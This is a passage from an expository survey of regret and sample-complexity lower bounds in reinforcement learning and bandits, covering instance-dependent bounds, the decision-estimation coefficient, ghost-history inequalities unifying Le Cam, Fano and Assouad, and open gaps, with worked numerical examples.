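episodes for every competing policy π′. Here V is the value of a policy, ρ_π is the probability that π visits a given state-action at a given stage, and ρ is the same probability under the agent's exploration. The sum runs over all stages and state-actions. The agent may choose both the exploration and the policy it returns, so the lower bound is the smallest number of episodes that satisfies every requirement.

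Because the numerator contains a squared difference, steps that two policies share add nothing to the number of episodes required. Suppose an environment has nine forced steps followed by a choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1. With ε = 0, finding the better policy takes about 800 log(1/δ) episodes. Now suppose that the choice comes first and leads to two separate chains of ten steps, whose total rewards also differ by 0.1. The agent must then estimate ten noisy rewards in each chain, which takes 8,000 log(1/δ) episodes.

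In general, the theorem holds only as δ approaches 0. PEDEL, an algorithm published by Wagenmaker and Jamieson in 2022, nearly achieves the bound when the best policy is clearly better than the next. But it stores a list of all deterministic policies, and with 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps there are 2¹²⁰ of them, or about 10³⁶. A later algorithm, PRINCIPLE, avoids the list but needs more episodes. No one knows whether any efficient algorithm can match the bound, as some do in bandits.

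### Environments without resets

Boone and Maillard study agents that are never reset, in any environment of finite diameter. Their example has two circles of five states each. Each step gives a mean reward of 2 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer circle, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. In one confusing alternative, the mean reward on the outer circle is 2.1 per step. The alternatives that are hardest to rule out have a mean outer reward barely above 2, so each outer step adds about 0.5 to the divergence. Over 100,000 steps, the agent has to take about 23 steps on the outer circle, which loses it about 23 in reward.

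The agent can't choose these 23 steps independently, because it has to walk round the circle and its visits to successive states must balance. But a good agent spends nearly all its time on the inner circle, where a tiny relative imbalance would outweigh the few exploratory steps. Boone and Maillard therefore merge each connected optimal region into a single state and apply the balance condition to what remains. They then show that the simpler condition, applied to the original environment, gives the same bound, because visits to optimal actions add no regret.

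Boone and Maillard also have to explain why only confusing alternatives matter, since other alternatives modify the optimal actions themselves. If a tiny increase in the reward of one optimal action would force every optimal policy to use that action, the agent must rule out such increases too. Smaller increases take more visits to rule out, so a consistent agent visits each optimal state-action more often than any multiple of log T. Boone and Maillard call this co-exploration, and it adds negligible regret compared with log T.

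The resulting constant is hard to calculate. In an ergodic environment, it is enough to check alternatives that change a single state-action pair. Without ergodicity, an alternative may need changes in several places at once. Each change adds reward and divergence, so finding the combination that is hardest to rule out resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items by weight and value. Boone and Maillard prove that even checking whether a proposed allocation of visits rules out every alternative is coNP-hard. Computing the whole bound is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP.

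*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* nevertheless gives an algorithm that achieves this constant in all such environments, so the bound is tight in the long run. The algorithm estimates the constant from data and explores accordingly, but a small change in the environment can change the constant abruptly. Two arms that both succeed with probability 0.6 have a constant of 0, since neither choice is a mistake. If one of them succeeds with probability 0.599 instead, the constant is about 480. No finite amount of data can rule out every small difference, so the algorithm smooths the optimisation problem before solving it.

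### One quantity for a class of environments

For a fixed number of interactions, a worst-case bound is still the better guide. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, express the search for the worst case as a game. The agent picks a probability distribution p over decisions, where a decision can be an arm or the policy for a whole episode. An opponent who knows p then picks an environment M from the class. For a reference environment R, the decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC, is

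min over p of max over M of [expected loss in M − γ × expected squared Hellinger distance between M and R].

The loss is the value the agent gives up compared with the best decision in M. The distance is between the outcome distributions of the chosen decision in the two environments, and it measures how much the agent would learn about whether R is correct. The number γ (not the discount factor here) is how much loss the agent accepts in return for one unit of distance. The coefficient of a whole class is the largest coefficient over all references R.

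The family with one better arm makes a good test. The reference has K fair coins, and in the alternative for arm k that coin has heads probability ½ + b. If the agent pulls arm k with probability p_k, it loses b(1 − p_k) in that alternative. The squared Hellinger distance between the two coins is close to b², so the expected distance is p_k b². The opponent picks the arm with the smallest p_k, and the agent's best reply is to make all the p_k equal to 1/K. The value of the game is then

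b(1 − 1/K) − γb²/K.

The opponent also chooses b. The coefficient is largest at b = (K − 1)/(2γ), where it equals (K − 1)²/(4Kγ), or about K/(4γ). Maximising over b replaces a step in the bandit proof of Auer and colleagues, who had to tune the difference between the arms to the number of rounds by hand.

Foster and colleagues prove that, for any γ, regret is at least on the order of the smaller of T × DEC and γ, provided the opponent uses only environments close to the reference. With K = 10 and T = 100,000, the two quantities are equal at γ = 450, where b is 0.01. In general, setting them equal gives the familiar rate √(KT).

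The same coefficient leads to an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, the agent estimates the environment from its data, uses the estimate as the reference R, and draws its decision from the distribution p that solves the game. If the DEC is small, the agent either loses little in that round or learns something. Its regret is at most T × DEC + γ × (estimation error). For a finite class, the estimation error is at most the logarithm of the number of environments in it.

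The table gives lower bounds that Foster and colleagues obtain this way. It leaves out logarithms and some powers of the horizon. In the linear problems, each decision or state-action pair has d known features.

| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | √(AT) | √(AT) |
| MDP with S states | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
| Exactly linear optimal values | 2^d | 2^d |
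| Linear bandit | √(dT) | d√T |
| MDP with linear transitions | √(dT) | d√T |

Even with optimisation, a prover still has to construct environments that keep the DEC large in order to show that it is large, and for the bandit these were the same ones as before. But the prover doesn't have to analyse the whole history, since the game involves only one round.

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) addresses two weaknesses of the 2021 bounds, including their restriction to nearby environments. According to Chen, Foster and colleagues, the improved version removes the penalty weight γ and lets the opponent choose any environment whose expected squared distance from the reference is at most 1/T, up to a constant. For the K arms, this limit gives b²/K = 1/T, so b = √(K/T), and multiplying the loss per round by T gives √(KT) directly.

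### Le Cam, Fano and Assouad in one inequality

The last two rows of the table fall short by a factor of √d. In a linear bandit, the average reward is a weighted sum of the d features, and the agent has to learn all d weights. The DEC, like Le Cam's method, compares the reference with one alternative at a time, so it doesn't account for how many possibilities the agent must distinguish. Fano's inequality does, and so does Assouad's method, which describes each environment by d binary features and adds up the losses from getting each one wrong.

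In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, Chen, Foster and colleagues derive all of these from one inequality. Draw an environment M at random and run the algorithm in it. Separately, draw a "ghost" history from a reference distribution that doesn't depend on M. Call a history good for M if the algorithm's loss on it would be below some level. Let s be the probability that the real history is good and g the probability that the ghost history is. Comparing the yes-or-no answers to "is the history good for M?" gives

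average KL between the real and the ghost history ≥ kl(s, g).

If the algorithm can collect only a little information, s can't be much larger than g. The inequality also holds for total variation, the squared Hellinger distance and many other distances. The older methods differ in how they choose its ingredients:

| Method | Environments | Distance | Chance g that a ghost history is good |
|---|---|---|---|
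| Le Cam | Two | Total variation | At most ½ |
| Fano | m, with no decision good in two of them | KL | At most 1/m |
| Assouad | 2^d, compared one feature at a time | Total variation | At most ½ for each feature |
| DEC | One, chosen after inspecting the algorithm | Squared Hellinger | Depends on the algorithm |

Le Cam's and Fano's methods require that no decision be good in two environments. The DEC does not, because the ghost inequality requires only that a history drawn from the reference is rarely good for M.

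The strength of the bound can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose one of ten coins, picked at random, has heads probability 0.6 and the rest are fair, and the agent must name the biased coin with probability at least ½. If the agent instead sees a ghost history, generated by ten fair coins, it names the right coin with probability 0.1. Averaging the log-likelihood ratio over the real history shows only that the agent flips the biased coin at least 25 times on average. Averaging over the ghost history shows that the agent makes at least 180 flips in total, on average, when all ten coins are fair.

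For linear bandits with d features, Chen, Foster and colleagues recover the correct rate by tracking the information an algorithm can gather over all rounds. They show that an agent needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds to get within ε of the best decision, while the DEC alone gives a lower bound of order d/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these bounds are a million and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

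They also introduce the fractional covering number N, defined so that the best guessing strategy finds a nearly optimal decision with probability at least 1/N in every environment. Learning requires on the order of log N rounds, and for a fixed accuracy, on the order of N rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. A bandit is therefore learnable in finite time exactly when N is finite.

The gap between log N and N is exponential, and no bound that depends on N alone could close it. Suppose one of 1,048,576 arms is better than the rest. If the arms are unrelated, the agent has to try a large share of them to find it. Now add 20 low-value arms, each of which gives a slightly higher reward if a different binary digit of the good arm's number is 1. The agent can then work out the number by pulling only these 20 arms, even though N has barely changed.

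### Following the whole reference history

Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, keeps the ghost history but calculates its properties step by step. Xu works backwards from the last round, as when computing an optimal policy, to find the most information any algorithm could gather and the highest probability that any algorithm's ghost history is good. A single coefficient such as the DEC can miss how the agent's earlier decisions affect what it can learn later.

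Xu also lets the prover choose which information to count. For example, if a bandit has 10 arms and each arm's success probability can take 100 values, identifying the environment takes up to 10 ln 100 ≈ 46 nats of information, but identifying the best arm takes at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

If a ghost history is good with probability at most g, and no algorithm can gather more than ½ log(1/g) − log 2 units of relevant information, then every algorithm loses at least half of the chosen level on average. When g is one in a million, the information limit is 6.2 units. Xu's upper bound on regret contains a similar logarithm, which depends on how many possible answers the agent starts with. This lower bound matches the upper bound when the two logarithms are of the same order and some further conditions hold. Xu verifies this for bandits with normally distributed rewards and for a type of linear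 bandit.

The main application concerns GP-UCB, a popular algorithm for choosing among many related actions. It estimates the reward of each action and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Its guarantees were weaker than the best possible rates, and researchers didn't know whether the analysis or the algorithm was responsible. For any α between 0 and ¼, Xu constructs a problem in which the best possible regret over T rounds is of order T^(1−α) at infinitely many values of T. Two standard versions of GP-UCB have regret proportional to T on this problem. With α = 0.2 and a million rounds, these orders are about 63,000 and 1,000,000. The problem contains many low-value actions that an agent could ignore while losing little reward, but their number increases the uncertainty bonus, so the algorithm keeps trying them.

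### Where a gap remains

For general classes, the upper and lower bounds based on the DEC still differ by the logarithm of the number of environments. An MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 12 stages has 2,160 free transition probabilities. If each can take 100 values, this logarithm can be as large as 9,900. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, attribute the gap to estimation, because the upper bound accounts for learning the entire environment, while the lower bound accounts only for exploring it. Chen, Foster and colleagues close the gap up to polynomial factors when the class is convex, meaning any mixture of two environments in the class also belongs to it.

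Liu and colleagues instead reduce the upper bound by estimating only value functions. In one standard setting, their method lowers the regret from order T^(2/3) to √T, or from 10,000 to 1,000 for a million episodes. It is the first method based on the DEC to match optimistic algorithms in that setting. They describe the exact tradeoff between estimating and deciding as largely unsolved.

Gaps also remain for bounds that depend on the given environment. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) studies MDPs whose transitions are linear in d features. It proves that if every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least Δ, any algorithm can have regret of order dH³ log K/Δ. The proof again uses hand-built pairs of environments in which the same action is a mistake in one and optimal in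 the other.

The best algorithm known so far has regret of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithms. The first term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d. The second is larger than the first unless Δ is below 1/(d⁴H²), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 10 features and 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a broad class of optimistic algorithms, including this one, cannot avoid the factor d² in the first term. Closing the gap will therefore take either an algorithm outside this class or a stronger lower bound.
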